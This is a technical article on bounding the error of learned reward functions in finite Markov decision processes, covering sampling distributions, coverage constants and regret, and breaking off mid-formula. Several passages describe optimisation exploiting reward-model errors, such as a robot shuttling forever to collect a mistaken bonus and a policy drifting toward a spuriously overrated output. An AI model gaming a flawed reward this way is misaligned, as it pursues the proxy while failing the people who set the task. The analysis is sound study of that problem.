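# Error bounds for learned reward functions under chosen sampling distributions in finite Markov decision processes

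## Background: decision processes, learned rewards and sampling distributions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent makes a sequence of decisions, receives a numerical reward for each, and looks for a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. For many tasks nobody can write down the reward, so engineers learn a reward function from human judgements or examples of good behaviour, and then train the agent on it. They check the learned function on a sample of situations, and how far they can rely on a low measured error depends on how they draw that sample. Error bounds for learned rewards make this dependence precise. The simplest setting for these bounds is a finite Markov decision process, where one can list every situation and every action.

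### Decision processes and return

A finite Markov decision process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), a reward function R(s,a), a distribution μ over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. P(s′|s,a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A state-action pair, or pair for short, is a state together with one action available in it, and N is the number of pairs.

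A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of discounted rewards,

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ,aₜ) ],

so a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its face value. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), as Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, point out. They also recall a classical fact: at least one deterministic policy, which picks a single action in each state, maximises the return from every starting state at once.

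A robot picks fruit in two fields, one near and one far. At each step it can either work, which leaves it where it is, or travel, which takes it to the other field, so there are four state-action pairs. Working earns 0.5 per step in the near field and 1 in the far field, and travelling earns nothing. The robot starts in the near field, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If it works there forever, its return is 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5. If it travels first and then works in the far field forever, its return is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, which is the highest any policy can achieve.

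### Occupancy distributions

The same returns come out of a simpler calculation that does not follow the robot through time. The occupancy distribution of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends at each pair:

d(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1−γ), so the factor 1−γ makes the shares sum to one. To connect d with the return, write the expected reward at step t as Σ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s,a), with the sum running over pairs. Multiply by γᵗ, add over t, and exchange the two sums, which is legitimate because the rewards are bounded and the weights shrink geometrically. Each R(s,a) then has the coefficient Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), which is d(s,a)/(1−γ). Hence

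J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ d(s,a) R(s,a).

| Pair | True reward | Share under "stay near" | Share under "go far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| near, work | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| near, travel | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| far, work | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| far, travel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 1/(1−γ) = 10, the formula gives 10 × 0.5 = 5 for the policy that stays near and 10 × 0.9 × 1 = 9 for the policy that goes far.

Return is thus linear in the occupancy distribution, although not in the action probabilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that finding the best policy therefore becomes a linear program, in which a linear function is maximised under linear constraints. The constraints express conservation of flow. Each state's total share must equal (1−γ) times its starting probability plus γ times the share that flows into it from all state-action pairs.

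Not every distribution over pairs meets these constraints. Equal shares of 1/4 on the robot's four pairs would give the near field a total of 0.5, but the constraint requires 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, since half of the pairs lead to the near field. Therefore, no policy of the robot visits the four pairs equally often, and sampling them equally requires a method other than running a policy from the start.

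### Learning a reward function

Write R̂ for the learned reward and D for the sampling distribution, the probabilities with which pairs enter the data. D plays its most direct part when the data are numerical labels. An engineer draws a pair from D, obtains a number y equal to R(s,a) plus noise with mean zero and variance σ², and fits R̂ by least squares. The expected loss on a fresh label is

E[(y − R̂(s,a))²] = Σ D(s,a) (R̂(s,a) − R(s,a))² + σ².

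The fit therefore weights the error at each pair by D(s,a). A pair with D(s,a) = 0 drops out of the sum, and the engineer cannot detect an error there from any amount of data without assuming that rewards at different pairs are related.

In practice, a label often covers a segment of behaviour. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated ratings from 1 to 10 for segments of up to 50 steps and fitted the sum of predicted rewards in each segment to its rating. They took the segments from the behaviour of four expert agents per environment, saved at 20 stages of training, so D is a mixture of the pairs that those agents visited. They expected this mixture to be representative, which is a reasonable hope for a policy that resembles the saved ones, but less so for other policies.

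To collect comparisons, a person is shown two segments or two answers and says which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring the first item is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ is the first item's reward minus the second's. The engineer picks the R̂ that makes the observed choices most likely. The sampling distribution is over pairs of items, and the likelihood depends only on the difference in reward within each pair.

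In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert demonstrates behaviour without judging single pairs, and the engineer looks for rewards under which that behaviour is optimal. The expert's occupancy distribution takes the place of D. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study the whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. The set always includes the constant reward, under which every policy is optimal.

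They also prove that a demonstrator who visits new pairs narrows the set if the demonstrator is known to be close enough to optimal. Their rewards are non-negative and sum to one. Suppose the earlier demonstrators visited m pairs in total, and consider the reward that equals 1/m on each of these pairs and zero elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal for this reward, so it stays in the set until someone visits other pairs. A new demonstrator who spends a share α of the time on other pairs falls short of the optimal normalised return by α/m. Knowing that the shortfall is less than α/m therefore rules out this reward.

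An engineer's freedom to choose D depends on their access to the process. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three kinds of access: a simulator that can be queried at any state-action pair, online interaction, and a fixed log of past behaviour. They mainly discuss sampling transitions, but the distinction also applies to reward labels. With a simulator, the engineer can choose any D, including the uniform distribution, which no robot policy produces. With online interaction, an engineer who labels only what the agent does can change D only through the agent's policy. With a fixed log, the engineer can choose only which entries to label.

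Much work on reward learning first fits a reward model and then uses it. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes an offline setting in which the reward model is learned from a static set of labelled behaviour and an agent then trains on it. The bounds here concern the case where R̂ is fixed before an agent optimises it.

### Error and regret

The pointwise error at a pair is e(s,a) = R̂(s,a) − R(s,a). Three summaries of it recur:

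- the average error, Σ D(s,a) |e(s,a)|;
- the average squared error, Σ D(s,a) e(s,a)²;
- the largest error, the maximum of |e(s,a)| over all pairs.

The average error is at most the square root of the average squared error, which is at most the largest error. Of the three, only the largest error does not depend on D.

Regret is the true return lost by optimizing the learned reward R̂ instead of the true reward R. If π\* is optimal for R and π̂ is optimal for R̂, the regret is J(π\*) − J(π̂), where J is the return under R. When several policies are optimal for R̂, the cautious convention is to use the one with the lowest true return. Chen and colleagues instead use "cumulative regret" for the total reward that an online learner forgoes while learning. The "suboptimality gap" of Kim and colleagues is the regret defined here multiplied by 1−γ.

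The link between pointwise error and return follows from the weighted sum. For a fixed policy, the return that R̂ predicts differs from the true return by

(1/(1−γ)) Σ d(s,a) e(s,a).

The weights are the policy's occupancy shares, while the average error uses D. Nothing forces the two to agree.

Suppose engineers choose which of the robot's pairs to label using a distribution D that gives probability 0.90 to work in the near field, 0.05 to travel from it, 0.02 to work in the far field and 0.03 to travel back. Their R̂ is correct except for work in the far field, where it is 0.5 instead of 1. The average error is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, which is small on a reward scale from 0 to 1. But under R̂ the return of going far is 10 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 4.5, below the 5 for staying near, so a robot that optimises R̂ stays near and has a regret of 4. The faulty pair's share under the policy of going far is 45 times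 its share under D. A policy's coverage constant is the largest such ratio over all pairs.

Suppose instead that R̂ is right about work in the far field and 0.5 too high for travel back from it. The average error rises to 0.015 and the largest error is still 0.5, but the robot loses no return, because working in the far field remains much better than leaving it. The average error under D, the error at each pair and the lost return are different quantities, and inferring one from another requires further facts about D and the decision process.

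Experiments show a similar gap. In the study by Metz and colleagues, the loss on held-out data fell during training for every type of feedback. Agents then trained on the learned rewards matched the experts in some environments, but in two simulated locomotion tasks, Swimmer and Ant, they did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. These results show that a falling validation loss is poor evidence about return, but they do not isolate the sampling distribution as the cause, since the ratings were coarse and agent training is itself imperfect. Optimisation can also widen the gap, because it searches for policies that R̂ rates highly, whether or not those ratings are correct. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy trained this way may drift from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model.

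### Differences that do no harm

A learned reward can differ greatly from the true one and still lead to the same optimal policies. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified two changes to a reward that preserve its optimal policies. One is positive rescaling, R̂ = cR with c > 0, which multiplies every return by c and so leaves the order of the policies unchanged.

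The other is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and set

R̂(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where the expectation runs over the next state s′. Along a trajectory the added terms telescope. The term γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) that enters at step t cancels against the −γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) that enters one step later, and only −Φ(s₀) survives. As Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, put it in a lemma, the return of every policy shifts by the same amount, the expected potential of the starting state with its sign reversed. A common constant added to all rewards is a special case, with Φ the same in every state. Comparisons of single answers to the same question cannot detect such a constant, and its invisibility does no damage to the choice of policy.

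If the robot's near field has potential 0 and its far field has potential 5, the shaped reward is 4.5 for travel to the far field, 0.5 for work there and −5 for travel back. The reward for work in the far field is the same as the one that caused a regret of 4 above, but the reward for travelling there makes up for it, so the return from going there is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 9.

The bonus for travelling to the far field is safe only because the journey back has a matching penalty. Suppose R̂ adds the bonus of 3 but no penalty. Shuttling between the fields then has a predicted return of 3/(1 − 0.81), about 15.8, compared with 12 for going to the far field and working there. The robot shuttles forever and picks no fruit, so its regret is 9. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any change other than rescaling and shaping can lead to suboptimal policies without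 further assumptions about the decision process.

| Learned reward | Average error | Average squared error | Largest error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 too low for work in the far field | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 too high for travel back | 0.015 | 0.0075 | 0.5 | 0 |
| True reward doubled | 0.47 | 0.245 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped with potentials 0 and 5 | 0.385 | 1.7675 | 5 | 0 |
| Bonus of 3 for travel to the far field | 0.15 | 0.45 | 3 | 9 |

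The robot loses almost half of its return with the reward that has the smallest average error in the table, and loses none with the two that have the largest. A small error can guarantee a small regret under suitable conditions on D, but regret can be zero even when the error is large.

The type of data determines which harmless differences remain after learning. Skalse and colleagues show that even exact returns for whole trajectories cannot distinguish a reward from its shaped versions when the potential is zero at the start, as it is for the robot. Exact labels for every state-action pair remove this ambiguity. Shaping is harmless only in the process it was derived from, because the added term depends on the transition probabilities. If the journey to the far field began to fail half of the time, the reward of 4.5 for setting out would no longer match the potential the robot gains.

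## What the average error says about the error at each pair

An engineer who checks a learned reward on pairs drawn from D usually gets one number, the average error. This number summarizes a list e of N pointwise errors, one for each state-action pair. Many lists have the same average, and the probabilities in D determine how large the entries can be for a given average.

### The two-sided bound

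Let Dₘᵢₙ be the smallest probability that D gives to any pair and Dₘₐₓ the largest. Each term D(s,a)|e(s,a)| of the average error lies between Dₘᵢₙ|e(s,a)| and Dₘₐₓ|e(s,a)|. Adding over all pairs gives

Dₘᵢₙ Σ|e(s,a)| ≤ Σ D(s,a)|e(s,a)| ≤ Dₘₐₓ Σ|e(s,a)|.

The left inequality is an equality when all the nonzero errors are at pairs with the smallest probability, and the right inequality is an equality when they are all at pairs with the largest. If the average error is ε, the total error Σ|e| therefore lies between ε/Dₘₐₓ and ε/Dₘᵢₙ. Under the uniform distribution over the N pairs, both bounds equal Nε, so the total error is exactly Nε.

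The bound for a single pair follows from the same sum. None of its terms is negative, so no term can exceed the whole. Hence D(s,a)|e(s,a)| ≤ ε, and

|e(s,a)| ≤ ε/D(s,a) ≤ ε/Dₘᵢₙ.

No bound on the largest error that uses only ε and D can be tighter than ε/Dₘᵢₙ. A reward function can have an error of ε/Dₘᵢₙ at one pair with the smallest probability and no error elsewhere. Its average error is then Dₘᵢₙ × ε/Dₘᵢₙ = ε, so it attains the bound.

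For the fruit-picking robot, with an average error of 0.01, the error can be at most 0.011 for work in the near field, which has probability 0.90 under D. But it can reach 0.2 for travel from the near field (probability 0.05), 0.5 for work in the far field (probability 0.02) and 0.33 for travel back (probability 0.03). The learned reward that reduced the robot's return by 4 units has an error of exactly 0.5 for work in the far field, the maximum for this average error.

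*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes more generally that a small distribution-weighted norm guarantees a small entry only where that entry's weight is large.

Converting average error to largest error matters because theory and practice have tended to use different measures. According to *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013), early results on approximate planning depended on the largest error, whereas most implementations fit a function by regression or classification and so control only an error weighted by some distribution. The bounds in that paper use the weighted norm but include a constant that depends on how strongly the process concentrates its visits. The factor 1/Dₘᵢₙ is cruder but requires no knowledge of the transitions.

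### Why the uniform distribution has the smallest factor

The N probabilities sum to one and each is at least Dₘᵢₙ, so Dₘᵢₙ is at most 1/N. The factor 1/Dₘᵢₙ is therefore at least N, and it equals N only when the sampling distribution is uniform. Under the uniform distribution, the worst-case error at a single pair is Nε.

Even in this best case, with uniform sampling over 1,000 pairs, the average error must be at most 0.0001 to guarantee that every reward is correct to within 0.1.

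A simulator makes it easy to sample all pairs equally. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses an algorithm that does this to learn the transitions and the expert's policy. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lets its learner choose each query based on all earlier answers, and each query returns a next state and an expert action. Neither learner sees reward labels, but both can choose which pairs to query.

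Without a simulator, the engineer has to find a policy that visits its least-visited pair as often as possible. Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026) study this problem for long-run visit frequencies in *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*. They weight each pair by importance and minimise the largest ratio of weight to frequency. When every weight is 1, the largest ratio is the factor 1/Dₘᵢₙ.

The robot's discounted shares are a small example of the same problem. The flow constraints require the share of travel from the near field to be at least 1.1/0.9 times the smallest share, so the four shares sum to at least 4.22 times the smallest. A robot that works with probability 0.45 in the near field and 0.5 in the far field reaches this minimum. Its factor is 4.22, compared with 4 for uniform sampling, so lacking a simulator raises the factor only slightly here. A carelessly chosen policy can have a much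 larger factor. If reaching some state takes 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, a robot that chooses at random gets there about once in a million attempts.

The same replacement of N by 1/Dₘᵢₙ appears in the theory of Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each pair. Chen and colleagues compare a version that updates all pairs equally often with one that updates only the pair it is visiting. To reach a small target error at every pair, the first needs a number of samples proportional to the number of pairs, while the second needs a number proportional to 1/Dₘᵢₙ. A pair with probability p receives about pT visits in T steps, so the rarest pair takes the longest to get enough visits. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) describes the linear dependence on 1/Dₘᵢₙ as unimprovable in general. These results count samples, while the bound above converts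 one error into another, but the least-visited pair is the limiting factor in both.

### Squared errors

Least squares controls the average squared error rather than the average error. Let δ be the square root of the average squared error, so that δ² = Σ D(s,a)e(s,a)². Each term of this sum is again at most the whole, which gives

|e(s,a)| ≤ δ/√D(s,a) ≤ δ/√Dₘᵢₙ.

Under uniform sampling the factor is √N, which is also the smallest possible. For 1,000 pairs it is about 31.6 instead of 1,000. The bound is again an equality when the reward function is wrong only at the rarest pair.

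Part of this improvement is only apparent, because δ is never smaller than the average error ε. Suppose D is uniform and only one pair has an error, of size E. Then ε = E/N and δ = E/√N, and both bounds equal E. If instead every pair has an error of size E, then ε and δ both equal E, and the bounds are NE and √N × E. Both are far above the true error, but the second is much closer to it.

The bound from squared errors is in fact never the looser of the two. To see this, compare

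Dₘᵢₙ Σ D(s,a)e(s,a)² ≤ Σ D(s,a)²e(s,a)² ≤ (Σ D(s,a)|e(s,a)|)².

The first step holds because Dₘᵢₙ ≤ D(s,a), and the second because squaring a sum of non-negative terms gives the sum of their squares plus non-negative products. Dividing by Dₘᵢₙ² and taking square roots gives δ/√Dₘᵢₙ ≤ ε/Dₘᵢₙ. An engineer who has measured both δ and ε should therefore use δ to bound the largest error.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the total error, Σ|e|, by √N × √(Σe²). Since Σe² is at most δ²/Dₘᵢₙ, the total is at most δ√(N/Dₘᵢₙ). Under uniform sampling this bound is Nδ, again a factor of N, and errors of size δ at every pair attain it. *Distributional Off-policy Evaluation with Bellman Residual Minimization* (2024) uses the same inequality for errors in estimated sampling probabilities, then replaces √N with 1/√Dₘᵢₙ, which is at least as large.

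If the engineer averages |e|ᵖ over N uniformly sampled pairs and takes the p-th root, the largest error is at most N^(1/p) times the result. This factor is about 5.6 for 1,000 pairs and p = 4, and it approaches 1 as p grows because the measured quantity approaches the largest error. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) reports a bound by Munos that similarly includes the p-th root of the constant for the distribution.

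### How a badly wrong reward can look accurate

The upper side of the two-sided bound limits how much a set of wrong pairs can add to the average. Suppose no pair has a probability above c/N, and R̂ is correct except at m pairs, where the errors have size at most E. Each wrong pair adds at most (c/N) × E, so

average error ≤ cmE/N.

Equality holds when each of the m pairs has probability c/N and error E. The constant c is at least 1 because the largest of N probabilities cannot be below 1/N, and c equals 1 for the uniform distribution.

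Learning theorists call a distribution σ-smooth if no set of outcomes has more than 1/σ times its uniform probability. On a finite set of pairs, this is the condition above with c = 1/σ. In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021), the condition prevents an opponent who chooses the learner's examples from concentrating on the hardest ones. The drawback here is that it also prevents a validation set from concentrating on the pairs where the learned reward is wrong.

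If m, E and c stay fixed while N grows, the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A process whose states consist of 20 yes-or-no features, with four actions in each state, has 4,194,304 pairs. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and R̂ is off by 1 at 100 of these pairs. The total error is 100, but the average error under uniform sampling is about 0.000024, which most engineers would accept. A policy optimized for R̂ can still return to a single overrated pair at every step. A threshold for the average error that is strict for a small process can therefore be worthless for a large one. To keep the same guarantee at every pair, the engineer has to lower the threshold in proportion to 1/N.

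### A thousand pairs under two distributions

Let N = 1,000, and compare the uniform distribution with one in which the k-th most probable pair has a probability proportional to 1/k. This second pattern is known as Zipf's law, and word frequencies in large bodies of text follow it approximately. For the probabilities to sum to one, each 1/k must be divided by

H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000 ≈ 7.485.

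The most probable pair then has probability 1/H, about 0.134, and the least probable has 1/(1000H), about 0.000134, so the factor 1/Dₘᵢₙ is 1000H, or about 7,485.

| | Uniform | Proportional to 1/rank |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.001 | 0.134 |
| Smallest probability | 0.001 | 0.000134 |
| Factor from average error to largest error | 1,000 | 7,485 |
| Factor from root of average squared error to largest error | 31.6 | 86.5 |
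| Total error if the average error is 0.01 | 10 | 0.075 to 74.9 |
| Most pairs with an error of 1 if the average error is 0.01 | 10 | 72 |

The last row assumes that both reward functions stay between 0 and 1, so errors cannot exceed 1. An average error of 0.01 then allows an error of 1 at ten pairs under uniform sampling, or at the 72 rarest pairs under the skewed distribution. If R̂ has an error of 1 at the 500 rarest pairs, half of the total, its average error is about 0.093 under the skewed distribution and 0.5 under uniform sampling.

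The skewed average depends heavily on which pairs have errors. A single error of 1 adds 0.134 to the average at the most probable pair and 0.000134 at the least probable. These values differ by a factor of 1,000 and equal the upper and lower limits of the two-sided bound. Here c = N × Dₘₐₓ, about 134, so the upper bound cmE/N is exact when the only wrong pair is the most probable one. It is loose when several pairs are wrong, because only one pair has the largest probability. With errors of 1 at the ten most probable pairs, the average is about 0.39 and the bound is 1.34.

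Under the skewed distribution, the error at the k-th pair is at most kHε, which is below the uniform bound of 1,000ε for the 133 most probable pairs. An engineer who cares mainly about common situations may reasonably prefer the skewed distribution. Its bound is larger than the uniform one at the other 867 pairs and also on average, since the mean of 1/D(s,a) over all pairs is about 3,746, compared with 1,000 for the uniform distribution. Gu and colleagues include this average and the worst case in one family of objectives, with a parameter that moves gradually from one to the other.

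The size of the process contributes more to the factor than this kind of skew does. H is approximately the natural logarithm of N plus 0.577, so for a million pairs it is about 14.4. Going from a thousand pairs to a million multiplies the uniform factor by 1,000 but less than doubles H, the extra factor from sampling by rank.

### Errors that the sampling distribution hides

If D puts all of its probability on pairs where R̂ is correct, the average error is zero however wrong R̂ is on the other pairs. The smallest probability, Dₘᵢₙ, is then also zero, so ε/Dₘᵢₙ gives no bound.

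Suppose the engineer validates R̂ on data from the robot's best policy, which never travels back. If R̂ assigns 3 to travelling back and is correct elsewhere, its average error on these data is zero, yet it makes the robot shuttle forever, as the unmatched bonus for the outward journey did. Logged behaviour often has such gaps. *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) points out that a policy may rule out several clearly bad actions. The smallest probability is then zero, which makes any guarantee based on it vacuous.

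Even if D must give every pair a positive probability, any R̂ that is correct for at least one pair can have an arbitrarily small average error for some D. Let E be the largest error of R̂, and let ε be any positive number below E. If the wrong pairs share a total probability of ε/E and the correct pairs share the rest, the average error is at most ε. Without information about D, a reported average error of ε therefore shows only that at least one pair has an error of ε or less.

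This can happen even when D is chosen honestly. Because least squares weights errors by D, a model that cannot fit every reward exactly tends to fit the frequent pairs better than the rare ones. If the engineer then draws the validation data from D as well, the validation error gives the least weight to the rare pairs, where the fit is likely to be worst. A model can therefore have good average accuracy over the observed comparisons and still have the weaknesses that Liu and colleagues expect optimisation to exploit.

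*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with one prompt and three outputs, which a generator produces with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The learned reward is 0.6 times the output's acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious score. It correlates positively with acceptability under these probabilities, but it is highest for the rare output, mainly because of the spurious score. If acceptability and the spurious score both lie between 0 and 1, the error at the rare output is at most 0.4 and adds at most 0.008 to the average error. Strongly optimising the learned reward still shifts the generator towards that output.

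Such an error may be harmless if optimisation is weak. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that wrong rewards for outputs improbable under the starting policy have a negligible effect on policy gradient, a method that adjusts the policy in small steps. An output's influence on each step is proportional to its current probability, so an improbable output stays improbable over the training period the proof covers. This helps when D resembles the starting policy, but it does not help with regret as defined here, which assumes that the agent optimises R̂ completely.

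Knowing the size of every error, but not where each one occurs, is not enough to determine the consequences. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares learned rewards that reverse the order of the best responses with others that reverse the order of the worst. Suppose the true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a fraction c of the responses is reversed. Integrating the error over the reversed part gives an average of c²/2 in both cases, and the largest error is c in both. Reversing the best or worst tenth therefore gives an average error of 0.005. But in the paper, inaccuracy among the best responses made the model's win rate collapse as optimisation moved it away from its starting point, whereas ordering roughly the top 40% correctly was enough for nearly optimal results.

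## How a change of policy multiplies the reward error

An agent that optimises a learned reward usually visits different state-action pairs from those in the data, so an error at one pair can count many times more towards the agent's return than towards the average error. Regret depends on two policies, the one optimal for R̂ and the one optimal for R, and an error can affect regret through either.

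### From reward error to lost return

Let d\* be the occupancy distribution of π\*, which is optimal for the true reward, and d̂ that of π̂, which is optimal for the learned one. Because return is linear in occupancy,

(1−γ) × regret = Σ (d\* − d̂) R.

Replacing R by R̂ − e splits the sum in two:

(1−γ) × regret = Σ (d\* − d̂) R̂ + Σ (d̂ − d\*) e.

The sum with R̂ compares the two policies under the learned reward. It cannot be positive, because π̂ is optimal for R̂. Dropping it and then taking absolute values gives

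regret ≤ (1/(1−γ)) Σ (d̂ − d\*) e ≤ (1/(1−γ)) Σ |d̂ − d\*| |e|.

The fruit-picking robot's R̂ is 0.5 too low for work in the far field. The two policies differ by 0.9 in their share of that state-action pair, so the bound is 10 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 4.5. The actual regret is 4. The bound is 0.5 higher because the derivation dropped the difference between the two policies' returns under R̂, which are 5 for staying near and 4.5 for going far.

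The signed sum in the middle is more informative than the absolute one. An error adds to it only if R̂ overrates a pair that π̂ visits more often than π\* does, or underrates a pair that π\* visits more often. Potential shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so it cancels from the signed sum. We can therefore subtract any shaping term from e before taking absolute values.

### The coverage constant

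The absolute sum contains no D. To bring in the average error, multiply and divide each term by D:

Σ |d̂ − d\*| |e| = Σ D |e| × (|d̂ − d\*| / D).

Shares are never negative, so the ratio in brackets is at most the larger of d̂/D and d\*/D. Let K̂ and K\* be the coverage constants of the two policies, that is, the largest values of these two ratios over all pairs. With ε for the average error,

regret ≤ max(K̂, K\*) × ε/(1−γ).

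No policy can spend more than its whole time at one pair, so neither constant exceeds 1/Dₘᵢₙ. This gives a cruder bound that requires no knowledge of the policies:

regret ≤ ε/((1−γ) Dₘᵢₙ).

A similar bound follows from the largest error, which is at most ε/Dₘᵢₙ. It is looser by a factor of two because |d̂ − d\*| can sum to 2.

Under the robot's skewed D, the coverage constant is 1.11 for staying near and 45 for going far. With ε = 0.01, the bound from these constants is 4.5 and the crude bound is 5, both close to the actual regret of 4. Under the uniform distribution, the constants are 4 for staying near and 3.6 for going far, but the same R̂ has an average error of 0.125, so the bound is 5. A more even D barely changes the bound for this R̂ because the average error rises about as much as the constant falls. A given R̂ does the same damage under any D, but D affects how much of that damage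 the engineer can detect. A rule that accepts any R̂ with an average error of at most 0.01 accepts this one under the skewed D and rejects it under the uniform one.

The bound can be very loose if the largest ratio belongs to a state-action pair for which R̂ is correct. For example, an unmatched bonus of 3 for travelling to the far field makes the robot shuttle forever. The average error of this reward under the skewed D is 0.15, so the bound is 45 × 0.15 × 10 = 67.5, although no policy can have a regret above 9. The factor 45 is the ratio for working in the far field, where R̂ is correct. Using only the ratio |d̂ − d\*|/D at the pair where R̂ is wrong, about 8.5, lowers the bound to 12.8.

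An engineer who knows the transition probabilities can use R̂ to compute π̂ and then K̂, but not K\*, which depends on the true reward. Before fitting R̂, they know neither constant, so a guarantee made in advance has to use the largest constant among all the policies that might turn out to be optimal. Coverability is the smallest value of this maximum over all choices of D.

### Ten actions and one mistake

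A problem with a single decision shows that the bound cannot be improved in general. Ten actions are available, one worth 1 and nine worth 0. Because there is only one decision, the occupancy distribution is the probability of each action, and 1/(1−γ) is 1. Suppose D is uniform and R̂ is correct except that it rates one of the bad actions at 1.01. The average error is 1.01/10 = 0.101. The agent picks the overrated action and earns 0 instead of 1, so the regret is 1. The policy gives this action a probability of 1 and D gives it 0.1, so K̂ is 10 and the bound is 1.01.

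If D samples the overrated action with probability 0.001 and divides the rest equally among the other nine, the average error falls to 0.00101 and K̂ rises to 1,000. The regret stays at 1 and the bound at 1.01.

| Errors in R̂ | Average error | Larger coverage constant | Bound | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bad action 1.01 too high, uniform D | 0.101 | 10 | 1.01 | 1 |
| The same, with D giving that action 0.001 | 0.00101 | 1,000 | 1.01 | 1 |
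| One bad action 0.505 too high, the good one 0.505 too low, uniform D | 0.101 | 10 | 1.01 | 1 |
| The good action 1.01 too high, uniform D | 0.101 | 10 | 1.01 | 0 |
| Every action 0.101 too high, uniform D | 0.101 | 10 | 1.01 | 0 |

If the overrated action is rated exactly 1, it ties with the good one. Under the cautious convention that the tie goes to the overrated action, the regret and the bound both equal 1, so the bound is exact.

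A deterministic choice here has a regret of either 0 or 1, so any regret bound below 1 guarantees the right choice. Under uniform sampling, an average error below 0.1 is enough. If D samples one action with probability 0.001, the average error must be below 0.001. If D never samples an action, no threshold on the average error guarantees the right choice.

### The version for squared errors

Least squares controls δ, the square root of the average squared error. For one policy with occupancy distribution d, write d|e| as (d/√D) × (√D|e|) and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

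Σ d |e| ≤ √(Σ d²/D) × √(Σ D e²) = δ √(Σ d²/D).

The χ² divergence of d from D is χ²(d‖D) = Σ (d − D)²/D. Since d and D each sum to 1, expanding the square gives χ² = Σ d²/D − 1, so Σ d²/D = 1 + χ². The change of policy therefore multiplies the reward error δ by at most √(1 + χ²).

For the regret, apply the same step to |d̂ − d\*|. The square (d̂ − d\*)² is at most d̂² + d\*², since the cross term only reduces it, and therefore

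regret ≤ (δ/(1−γ)) √(2 + χ²(d̂‖D) + χ²(d\*‖D)).

With ten actions and uniform sampling, each of the two policies has 1 + χ² = 10. When the whole error of 1.01 falls on one bad action, δ is 0.319 and the bound is √20 × 0.319 = 1.43, compared with a regret of 1. When the error is split equally between a bad action and the good one, δ is 0.226 and the bound is 1.01, so the squared version is almost exact when R̂ is wrong about both policies.

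Since Σ d²/D = Σ d × (d/D), 1 + χ² is the average of d/D over the pairs the policy visits. It never exceeds the coverage constant K and can be far smaller. Suppose a policy gives probability 0.01 to a pair that D samples with probability 0.0001, and spreads the rest of its probability in proportion to D. Then K is 100, but 1 + χ² is about 1.98. If R̂ is off by 0.1 at every pair, the squared version bounds the error in this policy's return by 0.14, while the bound from K is 10.

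Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove the one-policy inequality for language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The state is a prompt, the action is a whole answer, and D is the distribution of prompts and answers that trained the reward model. Their bound on the "reward shift" is √(1 + χ²) times the root mean squared error on the training distribution. The other two terms in their full result are the noise from evaluating on finitely many prompts and answers and the bias from truncating an estimated penalty. More evaluation data reduces the noise but not the reward-shift term.

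The factor √(1 + χ²) is at most the product of two parts. One measures how the prompts in use differ from the labelled prompts, and the other measures how the answers differ on the prompt where they differ most. A developer can compare the two parts to see which mismatch makes the bound large before collecting more labels.

This result bounds the gap between the predicted and true value of a single policy, not its regret. Suppose a robot stays near because R̂ is too low in the far field. If its predicted and true returns are both 5, the gap is zero, but its regret can still be 4. A regret bound must also account for the error in the predicted value of π\*, the optimal policy, which the robot did not choose.

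### What a penalty towards a reference policy adds

The bounds contain K̂ or χ²(d̂‖D), and an agent that optimises R̂ without restriction can make either very large. Developers of language models therefore usually hold the policy near a reference policy, often the model that produced the labelled answers. They subtract β × KL(π‖π_ref) from the learned reward, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

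KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π ln(π/π_ref),

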